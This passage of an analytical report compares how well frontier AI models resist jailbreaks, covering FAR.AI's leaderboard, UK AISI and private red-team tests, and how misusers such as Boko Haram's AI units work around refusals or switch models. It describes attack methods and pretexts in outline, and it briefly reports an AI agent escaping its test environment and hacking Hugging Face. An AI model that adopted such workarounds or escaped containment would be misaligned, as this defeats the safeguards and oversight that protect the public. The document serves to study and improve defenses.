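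FAR.AI gives the same $14,200 bound for every combination of model and domain that withstood the attacks, including Grok 4.5 in biology. The cost per attempt surely differed between models, so the team seems to have applied one common bound. That bound can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether either is harder to break than Grok 4.5 is in biology.

FAR.AI announced a spread of "more than a hundredfold" by comparing Grok's average of $58 with this bound, but the two figures were calculated differently. When both are calculated with the formula, the bound is 139 times Grok's cost in the chemical domain, 69 times its cost in cyber, and 24 times Gemini's cost in cyber. The true gap could be far larger, because the bound is only a minimum.

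The models' ranking is more trustworthy than the dollar amounts. When Timm and colleagues recalculated the costs with different assumptions, Grok's median cost across domains ranged from $120 for an attacker who screens strictly to $925 for one who doesn't screen at all. But Grok stayed the cheapest model to break and Gemini the second cheapest. Oddly for a price, the estimated cost falls when the threshold for a universal jailbreak rises, partly because a stricter threshold takes fewer attempts to confirm.

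### Biology was the exception

Both of the weaker models did well in biology, which suggests that their developers know how to build strong safeguards but had not applied them elsewhere. Gleave gave mostly practical reasons for this. Developers started with biology because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and safeguards take about a year to make ready for a public product. Biology also has a clearer line between acceptable and dangerous questions than chemistry does. International conventions list chemical weapons agents by name, and the sensitive information is how to manufacture them, which overlaps heavily with ordinary industrial chemistry.

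Grading errors may have exaggerated the difference. A human check found that the grader missed a third of the real successes in biology, compared with 11% in cyber. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would score only 67% and fall short of the threshold. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because ten attacks passed the threshold in biology against Grok 4.3. Still, finding no universal jailbreak in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cyber.

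Firmer evidence comes from requests that the companies' systems blocked before the model began to answer. Without a jailbreak, Google's system blocked nearly all of the biology requests and none of the cyber ones, while SpaceXAI's system blocked more than 80% of the biology requests and none of the cyber or explosives ones. Both companies evidently had a working filter for biology but little or nothing like it for most other domains.

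At this stage, Anthropic's system blocked every request in all five domains. OpenAI's system blocked most of the biology and cyber requests but few of the others. The attacks still failed against GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain, so its other safeguards must have stopped the remaining requests. Two quite different designs withstood the same attacks, which supports FAR.AI's choice to leave the design to each developer.

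In biology, the four companies had reached a similar level without a formal standard, but the voluntary commitments had already worked as a loose one. The attacks succeeded against two of the four models in domains that the commitments emphasized less. The similarity in biology therefore doesn't prove that companies will reach the same level without any standard.

### What the test left out

FAR.AI excluded adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies each refusal and adjusts the next prompt. They are expensive to run on a large scale but are the most promising way to attack a well-defended model. Gleave says a determined expert can break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in weeks, so "held" means only that these 1,500 fixed attacks failed.

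All the tests took place in plain chat, although much serious misuse, especially in cyber, would involve agents that run programs and work through many steps. FAR.AI has since tried an adaptive attack on Qoder, a command-line coding assistant. According to a summary on FAR.AI's *News* page, the attack succeeded on 27 of 30 malicious cyber requests. Qoder is not one of the four products on the leaderboard, but the result is a reason not to assume that safeguards tested in chat will hold elsewhere.

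The leaderboard's first edition has no open-weight models because FAR.AI is still working out how to judge them fairly. Gleave says that the organization tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. In May 2026, FAR.AI reported that low-skill attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain it tried. The leaderboard team used a jailbroken copy of that model to draft its harmful requests. For any attack that DeepSeek-V4-Pro is capable enough to help with, it is a cheaper option than Grok at $102.

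Nobody checked whether the jailbroken answers were correct. The grader looked for specific, relevant detail, which can still be wrong. A group at ETH Zurich found that jailbreaks could reduce a model's accuracy by up to 92%, a loss it called the "jailbreak tax". Later work at Anthropic, however, found that the tax nearly disappears in newer, more capable models. Gleave concludes that nobody should rely on this tax for safety.

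To check the grader, FAR.AI's red teamers labeled 600 answers themselves. The grader agreed with them on 89%. It wrongly reported a jailbreak in only 2.3% of the cases where there was none, but it missed 23.6% of the real ones. The published counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. The check is less informative about the strongest models, because none of the 200 answers it included from older Claude and GPT models was a real jailbreak, so it couldn't measure how often the grader misses jailbreaks of those models.

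FAR.AI also works with some of the companies it ranks. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* describes how it helped OpenAI test GPT-5 and improve its safeguards. FAR.AI also receives funding from the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum supports. Favoritism seems a less serious worry than the chance these companies have had to prepare for FAR.AI's methods. But Google has also made fixes in response to FAR.AI's findings, and the attacks worked against its model.

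An unrelated tester got a similar ranking. F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security vendor, scored models on its own index in July, giving Claude Sonnet 5 93.08 and Grok 4.3 16.25. When it added newer models in August, Claude Fable 5 entered at the top for security and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. F5 also has commercial interests, but they differ from FAR.AI's.

### A floor built from other companies' defenses

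It is difficult to decide how secure a model should be, because that depends on who might attack it, what they want and what else they could use. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard avoids most of that question by requiring developers to use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of the 67 techniques can reliably elicit dangerous help in the five domains. FAR.AI justifies this requirement by pointing out that other developers already stop these attacks in products they sell.

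Failing the standard therefore proves that a model gives dangerous help in response to widely available methods, and that a developer can prevent this, as at least one competitor has shown. A company whose model fails can't argue that prevention is impossible, though it can still argue that prevention costs too much.

A lack of ability also probably doesn't excuse weak safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about two years of testing with most of the leading developers, Davies of the UK AI Security Institute attributed the improvement in safeguards to engineering investment. A model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks.

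Passing proves much less than failing. If the 1,000 random attacks were a fair sample of the 100 million possible ones, and none was a universal jailbreak, about 300,000 universal jailbreaks could still exist among the rest. Techniques that FAR.AI left out might also work.

This method can show that a company falls short only if a competitor does better. If all four companies had neglected chemical weapons, it could not have shown that any of them fell short. It also doesn't settle how many legitimate users a developer should inconvenience. The leaderboard does not measure needless refusals, and the safeguards that did best on it may cause many. Gleave once asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, and the system treated this as a biology question and passed it to an older model.

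### Newer tests and newer models

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched its Safety Index on December 1, 2026. The index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of similar harmless requests it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that without the second measure, a model that refused everything would get the best score. The index draws on four public evaluations and a new one that uses common jailbreak techniques.

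The index includes open-weight models, which Artificial Analysis runs on its own computers without any safety filters, as a motivated attacker would. It tests hosted models through their developers' own services, with their filters on. This answers FAR.AI's problem of how to treat open-weight models, at least for readers who care more about the result than about how hard each developer tried. But a combined score can hide a serious weakness. A model that refuses nearly everything could score well and still have one reusable jailbreak that defeats it in a whole domain, which is what FAR.AI looks for.

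Artificial Analysis hopes to set a baseline for the industry. It developed a list of risks to accompany the index with NVIDIA, Microsoft and more than twenty other organizations. Its named partners include none of the four companies that FAR.AI tested.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, comes closer to covering adaptive attacks. Gray Swan holds public competitions with cash prizes and tests new models with the attacks that people invent there. It keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data. It has tested 54 models on chemical and biological weapons and reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

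| Model (November 2026) | Chemical | Biological |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |

If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once within about 12 attempts on Gemini 4 Neon and 49 on GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures can't be converted into FAR.AI's because a single success is not a universal jailbreak. None of these three models did better in biology than in chemistry, although the two sets of attacks may not be equally hard.

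In Gray Swan's November competition, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to models whose names they could not see. About 2.8% of the messages broke through. The rate ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, to 11.4% for the least resistant, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded at least once. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) also reported large differences in how models behave when they act autonomously, with open-weight models doing worst.

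The companies at the bottom of FAR.AI's ranking appear to have improved since July. Gemini 4 Neon still let through chemical attacks at four times the rate of GPT-6.2 Astra and biological attacks at twice the rate, but in July the count was 18 universal jailbreaks for Google and none for OpenAI. Grok appears to have improved more. A later ranking, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, has Grok 4.7 High in third place with 93.31, after Grok 4.3 scored 16.25 and Grok 4.5 started at the bottom. Claude Sonnet 5's score also rose between F5's rankings, from 93.08 to 98.00, so either the test or the model's safeguards must have changed, but a change of that size would explain only a small part of Grok's gain.

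This evidence suggests a narrower gap among the leading hosted models but doesn't prove it, because the newer tests use different attacks and measures. Running FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks on the newer models would be a much better check. FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard with each major release. Its News page lists no later edition, although the leaderboard's site could have been updated without an announcement.

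It is harder still to credit the publication with the improvement. The timing fits, and FAR.AI gave the companies what they needed to respond by sending them an unredacted report before it published. Companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. But SpaceXAI had already closed its gap in biology before the leaderboard existed, and if good safeguards take a year to build, much of what appeared in the autumn was probably under way by July. A company could also have raised its scores just by training its models on the published types of attack.

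Publishing a flaw doesn't always get it fixed. When FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May, a jailbreak published for the previous model still worked unchanged.

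## What independent red teams found, and what companies did with it

When FAR.AI tested GPT-5 for OpenAI in 2025, its red team bypassed every real-time safeguard. OpenAI mitigated the flaw before releasing the model, according to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, a FAR.AI newsletter that withheld the details for a disclosure period. Outside red teams often test models before release, with the developer's cooperation. Their findings protect the tested model's users first, and protect other people only if other companies learn from them.

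### How an outside test runs

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes one such test, which ran from May to August 2025. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the chain of thought of the monitors that check conversations. It also stopped banning the testers' accounts. Real attackers have none of these advantages, but testers who can see why a monitor blocked a prompt find weaknesses much faster than testers who have to guess.

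The two teams met about once a week. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI decided what to do about each. Some reports led to engineering fixes, others to changes in policy enforcement or further training of OpenAI's classifiers. Then the institute attacked the new version. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker.

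No outside body decides whether a fix is good enough for release, and the developer controls much of what the public learns. A system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model, gives the results of outside tests but rarely the prompts or the full test conditions. OpenAI says the safeguards section of its GPT-5.6 card summarizes a longer internal report and omits details that might help attackers. Omitting them is sensible, but it makes the results hard to compare.

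Security professionals who are paid to break into computer networks have more settled practices than AI red teams. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red-teaming and 69 about cyber red-teaming. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, in which testers and client agree on the scope and rules. The paper recommends that AI red teams adopt formal rules of engagement. If those rules were published, readers could also interpret results such as "six hours" or "nothing found".

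### Who does the testing

UK AISI has tested the safeguards of several successive OpenAI models and of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has mostly measured what OpenAI's models can do. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave CAISI a version with reduced refusals so that safeguards would not interfere with the testing. CAISI did test the security of ChatGPT Agent in 2025, but against outsiders taking over a user's session rather than users seeking help with a weapon. CAISI built an attack that worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

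OpenAI also works with private red-teaming organizations, and used four for each of its last two major releases. They return for repeated launches, so they already know the company's policies. Nonprofits such as FAR.AI do similar work, and can also publicly compare competing companies.

Bug bounties bring in more people. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI invited researchers and accepted applications from others, then challenged them to solve a series of biology problems with a single jailbreak. Bounty participants attack the released product as a real attacker would, usually without seeing how its filters classify requests.

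*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), quotes Anthropic's January 2026 report of 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. The testers did find jailbreaks that worked on fewer requests. The totals work out to nearly two attempts a minute, so many attempts were probably automated or quick variations, and the testing may have been less deep than its volume suggests.

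### Why the same models held and broke

| System tested | Testers | Effort | Outcome | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's defenses, January 2026 | Red teamers | 1,700 hours | No universal jailbreak | CNAS |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | UK AISI | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak for cyberattacks | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | UK AISI | Hours, then days | Jailbreak for single exchanges, then for agent work | CNAS |
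| GPT-5.6 Sol, summer 2026 | UK AISI | Often hours | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Four private red teams | Not published | None that met OpenAI's criteria | OpenAI |

Only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks in July, but UK AISI broke both. The results are compatible because FAR.AI set its attacks in advance, while UK AISI's experts could change theirs after every refusal.

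A red team can find a working attack much faster if it learns which parts of each attempt worked. Suppose an attack has four parts, each with ten possible versions, and only one version of each part works. A team that learns only whether the whole attack succeeded may need 10,000 tries, while one that learns which parts worked needs at most 40. UK AISI was much closer to the second case because OpenAI showed it the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and the labels the classifiers assigned.

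The institute also attacked GPT-5.6 Sol before launch, and OpenAI then worked to block the specific jailbreaks it reported. FAR.AI later tested the released product. Gleave says FAR.AI's experts need weeks to break models this well defended. Defenses that take hours to break with inside information and those that take weeks without it are plausibly similar, although the teams and their methods also differ.

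A fixed set of attacks therefore tests whether a model meets a minimum standard, that it can resist someone with known techniques and a few hundred dollars. A model that passes can still fail against expert testers within a day. Expert testing shows how much skill and patience it takes to get past the model's safeguards, which matters more against a state or a well-funded criminal group.

The time experts need to jailbreak a model is a useful measure of progress. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, though the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. The time needed also depends heavily on the type of misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The published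 tests can't be used to rank companies by expert time because they don't use the same team, access, domain and definition of success for each company.

Automated searches have not replaced experts. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours (about 80 years on one chip) on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. The best attack it found barely reduced the model's capability. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks under the attack, compared with 83.6% normally. With the safeguards on, it solved 10% at first and none after OpenAI improved the safeguards. Yet UK AISI found other universal jailbreaks in every round of its tests.

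GPT-6 Astra is probably harder to jailbreak than earlier models, but its test result may overstate the improvement. OpenAI counted a jailbreak only if it unlocked help that the policies forbid and left the model able to do the task well, which OpenAI measured on a benchmark of software exploits. For GPT-5.6, the first screen was whether an attack drew forbidden answers on several examples. Astra's testers may also have had less access. OpenAI says they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, but doesn't mention the monitor's reasoning, which it had shown to GPT-5.6's testers. OpenAI's own searches, which used that kind of inside information, found new jailbreaks that drew help with developing exploits. OpenAI says it has mitigated them.

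### What a fix covers

UK AISI developed a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in six hours that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then made several changes to its safeguards, but the institute could not check whether they worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI says the final version blocked all the verified severe cyber jailbreaks from its other outside red-teaming campaigns, but there is no independent confirmation that it blocks the institute's jailbreak.

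OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the jailbreaks that UK AISI reported for GPT-5.6, but the institute still expects further testing to find similar ones. Sinha and colleagues point out that many well-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix, whereas a small code change often repairs an ordinary software flaw. They suggest treating such a weakness as a class and each working attack as a separate flaw within it. Under that scheme, a company can truthfully say it fixed every jailbreak reported to it even if the underlying weakness remains.

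Fixing single jailbreaks still has some value. Gleave noted in the Cognitive Revolution interview that a company can retrain an external filter quickly and cheaply, without changing the main model. An attacker who uses a jailbreak widely is then likely to lose it and have to spend weeks finding another. This works only if the company notices the attack, and it doesn't protect a competitor whose model has the same weakness.

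### From one company's flaw to everyone's test

Every company could add a new type of attack to its tests. OpenAI already reuses known attacks in its own tests to some extent. It measured its monitors against the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI found in 2025, and it reruns old jailbreaks on new models. But there is no public example of a jailbreak found privately at one company being added to all the other companies' tests.

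FAR.AI tested whether leading models would try to persuade simulated users of harmful positions, such as support for extremism. Many tried without any jailbreak. FAR.AI disclosed the results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that newer models from all three made far fewer attempts, with drops of more than 50 percentage points in some cases, and credits the disclosure with prompting fixes at OpenAI and Google. This one finding improved several companies' models, but it was easy to act on because the models were complying with plain requests. The companies did not have to defend against someone trying to get around their safeguards.

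Findings about attacks that are harder to stop have spread less well. In 2024, FAR.AI found that combining jailbreaks with fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own examples) strips out safeguards more effectively than fine-tuning on harmful examples alone. The method still worked almost completely when FAR.AI tried it on later models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated adaptive attack that CNAS calls the strongest of its time. Five months later, FAR.AI's leaderboard, the most direct comparison of the four big developers, did not cover such attacks, because FAR.AI meant it to test a minimum standard.

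Companies could also copy a defense that has worked elsewhere. Anthropic described its combination of a probe and a stronger classifier in January 2026. That summer, OpenAI introduced probes for GPT-5.6 Sol. When a probe is triggered, the system pauses the answer while a second check determines whether to block it. The designs are similar, but OpenAI already used a two-stage filter, and its system card lists no Anthropic paper on classifiers in its references. OpenAI may have borrowed the idea or developed it independently. No documented case of direct copying has turned up.

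Gleave credits the companies with publishing their general methods, but thinks they could share more. Training code is tied to each company's systems, but the questions a model should refuse, or a recipe for generating them, would be useful to anyone. In biology, a list of the most dangerous questions could guide an attacker, so Gleave wants companies to exchange it privately. Companies seem to have little to lose by sharing, but none has much incentive to go first. At a FAR.AI workshop, developers resisted even a proposal to notify each other before training models that reason in a form people can't read, because they feared giving away trade secrets.

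The third route, in which testers help write the grading rules, has a clearer example. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, wrote a rubric called BioTIER that sorts biology requests by how freely a model should answer them. OpenAI published Astra's BioTIER results. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thinks a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

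On OpenAI's own biology tests, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the severe prompts and 97% of the dual-use ones, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. SecureBio used different prompts, so the gap between the two sets of results doesn't prove that either grader is wrong. SecureBio has also noted that the answers its rubric counts as failures vary widely in risk. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's scores would think Astra rarely gave unsafe answers. If every developer published results on the same outside rubric, the public could at least see where their policies differ.

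### What testers depend on

OpenAI's agreements with both government institutes are voluntary. The safeguards section of the Astra system card reports no test by UK AISI, which broke GPT-5.6 in every round, even though Astra has much greater cyber abilities. OpenAI gives no reason, and UK AISI may have tested Astra without the section mentioning it. A common standard could bar companies from choosing which testers' results to publish.

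Independent testers often have little time. SecureBio had one week in April 2026 to assess the biological abilities of two early versions of GPT-5.5, neither quite the same as the released model, and it did not systematically test how well the safeguards resisted jailbreaks. The private red teams had more than a month with GPT-5.6. Finding a jailbreak in a brief test is strong evidence against a model, but failing to find one is only weak evidence in its favor.

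Funding creates a different problem, because a contractor that embarrasses a client may not get the next contract. FAR.AI listed foundations and UK AISI among its main funders in 2025, which makes it less dependent on the companies, though not fully independent of the government's own testers. In the same newsletter, FAR.AI asked for up to $4 million more a year and listed red-teaming among the areas its existing donors did not cover.

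Companies disagree about which red-team findings are serious, even when the findings come from a well-funded team with good access. Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that when FAR.AI reported what it considered a severe universal jailbreak, one developer replied that the problem was "not on our roadmap", while another treated the same kind of output as its top priority. For other findings, the two developers' priorities were reversed. An attacker can then use the model whose developer chose not to fix the flaw, and the number of serious flaws a company reports depends as much on how it defines "serious" as on how secure its models are.

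Gleave wants developers to publish the rubrics they use to rank jailbreaks. The parts they agree on could become a de facto standard, and researchers could work on the rest in the open. Work on a shared standard is furthest along in cybersecurity, partly because governments are now involved. Anthropic has begun drafting a shared severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

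## Observed misuse: do blocked attackers move to another model?

The case for a safeguard floor assumes displacement, meaning that a blocked attacker moves to another model, tool or method. Timm and colleagues write that attackers stopped by one model "could potentially shop around" for another. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher who interviewed former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, was more definite in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026): "We are only as strong as the weakest one." Records of real misuse show attackers using several companies' models, but they rarely show whether a refusal contributed to this.

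### What six blocked actors did next

AI companies' reports on banned accounts describe what the account holders asked for, but seldom what they did after a refusal. Six cases, five from company reports and one from Juelich's interviews, give some idea of what a blocked actor did next.

| Actor | What blocked them | What happened next | Moved to another model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russian-speaking malware developer | ChatGPT refused direct requests | Asked ChatGPT for harmless-looking pieces | No sign of it |
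| Hacker linked to China | Gemini refused | Gave Gemini an innocent reason | No sign of it |
| Boko Haram's AI units | Chatbots sometimes refused | Reworded requests, asked trainers, changed accounts | Unclear |
| "Stop News", a Russian influence operation | OpenAI banned it | Came back to ChatGPT | Used other models for video |
| "A2Z", an influence operation | OpenAI banned it in 2024 | Anthropic caught the same actor in 2025 | Possibly |
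| User linked to Chinese law enforcement | ChatGPT refused to plan an operation | The operation went ahead without ChatGPT | Possibly |

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says its model refused the malware developer's direct requests, such as one for a program that records keystrokes. The developer then asked for separate pieces of code that also have innocent uses, and probably assembled them elsewhere. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2025) describes a similar case with Gemini, in which a hacker got help finding weaknesses in a compromised system by claiming to be a contestant in a hacking competition.

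OpenAI calls the A2Z case a striking illustration of how threat actors "can hop between models", but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said when the actor first used Claude. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) says the connection suggests that the actor was using both tools, but it may have been doing so before the ban.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) provides the best evidence that a refusal failed to stop an operation. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The same user had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff and used AI models, especially Chinese ones, running on its own systems. The staff may have used one of those models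 to plan the campaign, or they may have planned it without AI.

Using several models isn't in itself evidence that an attacker was blocked on one and moved to another. The Stop News operation had ChatGPT write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video generators. A Chinese-language phishing group asked ChatGPT how to automate more of its work with DeepSeek, though OpenAI couldn't confirm that the group did so. Both cases look like attackers choosing different models for different tasks, which they might do without being refused.

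At most three of the six (the two possible cases and Boko Haram's units) moved to another model because a company had blocked them. None is known to have given up, but people who give up rarely end up in a report. Six cases collected this way can't provide an estimate of s, the share of refused attackers who switch. The counterterrorism nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism may have a larger set. It has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, involving at least 11 tools, according to *Guardrails Under Test*, an article about its benchmark. Finding out whether those tools refused, and what the plotters tried next, would help more than further examples of misuse.

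The clearest case of someone switching models because of a refusal involves defenders. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that investigators then had to use an open-weight model because closed models refused to help with the defensive analysis.

### Rephrasing is easier than moving

In its pilot benchmark, Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Each test was a single question with no jailbreak and no second attempt. The models complied 17% of the time when the user stated a harmful purpose, and 42% of the time when the user made the same technical requests but claimed to be doing research.

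A refused user can try a new pretext on the same model within seconds, and has little reason to switch models until pretexts stop working. Pretexts now mostly fail on the best-guarded models. But most of the recorded cases are from 2024 and 2025, when rewording a request was often enough, so they probably understate how often strong safeguards will lead attackers to switch models.

A blocked attacker who does move has many models to choose from. In the same pilot, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what a web search would find. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported in October 2026 that three in five models failed the organization's safety test.

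### Boko Haram's AI units

Juelich's study is the most detailed account of how an armed group uses chatbots. It draws on 57 interviews with 27 former Boko Haram members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Both of the group's main factions had set up units to put commanders' questions to AI systems and pass the answers back. One former commander described a unit of 23 people working in a solar-powered room, according to *‘Just ask Grok’* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by the Dominican Republic Post. Foreign trainers, some of them linked to Islamic State, supplied laptops, helped set up accounts and taught selected members how to get past refusals.

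The units used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Former members said the tools sometimes refused requests, but that this was manageable. Trained users worked around the restriction, asked the trainers for help, or moved to another account if a company blocked the first. That list does not include moving to a different company's model, but the units had paid subscriptions on several platforms, so they could have switched without thinking it worth mentioning to an interviewer years later.

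The New York Times' *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle* describes Boko Haram as "platform agnostic". It also quotes Daniel Byman, a terrorism expert at Georgetown University, who said that terrorist groups were "mixing and matching" AI systems to avoid the companies' guardrails. Byman's statement is the most direct claim that displacement happens, but it is a general description without a documented case.

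An organization that already pays for several chatbots can switch between them at almost no extra cost. Supporters with less money can share the expense. DW cites two researchers who saw extremists on messaging channels exchanging prompts and splitting the price of ChatGPT subscriptions. If one member of such a group finds a model with weaker safeguards, they can tell the others.

Sources disagree about how much the chatbots helped. Former members described more powerful explosives and attacks that needed fewer fighters, but the study does not measure the improvement or claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. A Google spokesman told the Times that the company's experts had reviewed the work and found the responses "neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse." But one former commander said the group had received answers on everything, which sounds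 partly like a boast.

The methods in the study mostly date from before 2025, although *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports use as late as mid-2025. The group therefore never faced the models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks in July 2026. Its history shows that trained, persistent users could beat the safeguards of the time on several services. It is still unknown what such users do when one service resists them for weeks.

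### What companies can't see

OpenAI can see when a refused user rewords a request, but if the user switches to Grok, OpenAI sees only that the conversation stopped, just as it would if the user had given up. SpaceXAI sees a new customer with no history of refusals. Someone who runs an open-weight model on private hardware leaves no record with any AI company. Company reports therefore overrepresent users who rephrase their requests relative to those who quit or switch.

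When companies learn about events elsewhere, it is often from careless users, and more careful attackers presumably reveal less. OpenAI knew about the campaign against Japan's prime minister because someone pasted status reports into ChatGPT. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes influence accounts that used ChatGPT to polish internal work reports, which revealed how the operators thought about operational security.

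Published cases may also be unusually dramatic. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that someone had used its coding tool to run an extortion campaign against 17 organizations. According to CoinGeek's *AI tools used for spam, not cybercrime*, a Cambridge team that studied underground forums did not find that such use was widespread. Forum members mostly used coding assistants the way ordinary programmers do.

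Together, two companies can find displacement that neither could find alone. OpenAI recognized the A2Z actor only because Anthropic had published a detailed report. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert who wants to make this kind of matching routine, told the Washington Examiner that the evidence is scattered among AI companies, intelligence agencies and outside researchers. She proposed a center where cleared officials and company representatives could combine it. A simpler test would need no information about individuals. After one company tightens a filter, its competitors could check whether similar requests to their own models increase in the following weeks.

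### How often crime moves

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades, usually by checking whether crime rises nearby after someone protects a target. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of practical measures against crime. Of their 574 observations of whether crime had moved, 26% showed some displacement. In 27%, crime also fell among targets that the measure did not cover, an effect called diffusion of benefits. In the 13 evaluations with enough data to compare the two, the amount of crime displaced tended to be smaller than the amount prevented. *Crime Displacement* (Johnson, Guerette and Bowers, 2014) also concluded that displacement is far from inevitable and seldom cancels the gain.

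These figures can't be used in the formula for s, because the 26% is the share of observations with any displacement and doesn't measure how many offenders moved. Evaluators also find it easier to count burglaries in the next street than to notice that a burglar has taken up fraud. Still, the reviews are a good reason not to assume that everyone who meets an obstacle goes around it. Diffusion of benefits could happen with AI too, since a person refused by one chatbot may assume that all of them refuse.

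Steering locks on cars are a closer parallel to a safeguard floor. West Germany required them on all cars, old and new, in the early 1960s, and car theft fell sharply. Britain required them only on new cars from 1971. *Crime as Opportunity* (Mayhew et al., 1976) found that thieves in Britain then stole fewer new cars and more old ones. The locks worked much better in West Germany, where no cars were left without them.

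Most of this research concerns common crimes, which are often opportunistic. Terrorist groups seem to adapt more. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) found that metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings but were followed by more of other kinds of hostage-taking. Separate company policies may prevent a good deal of harm if AI misusers resemble car thieves, but an organized group will probably look for another way.

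Switching should also be easier with software than with physical targets. A burglar who moves to a new neighborhood has to travel, learn the area and risk being noticed. A chatbot user can paste the same prompt into another window, and intermediaries such as OpenRouter sell access to many companies' models through one account. Bans are also easy to get around for now. Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic has barred people in China from opening accounts, yet everyone Gleave knows there has one, because resellers supply them. Gleave suggests requiring a minimum deposit for new accounts, so that repeatedly replacing them becomes expensive but nobody has to prove their identity.

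FAR.AI's results suggest that attackers can reuse some jailbreaks when they switch models, at least between weakly guarded ones. Of the same 500 expert-chosen attacks, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least 116 attacks (385 + 231 − 500) must therefore have worked on both, though not necessarily in the same domain.

### The models nobody can recall

Gleave expects that if every American developer adopted the best safeguards now in use, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China. Some open-weight models are at least as safe as closed ones while their safeguards are in place. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, the safest models were Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, with China's MiniMax close behind. But anyone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and its developer can't withdraw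 copies that have already been downloaded.

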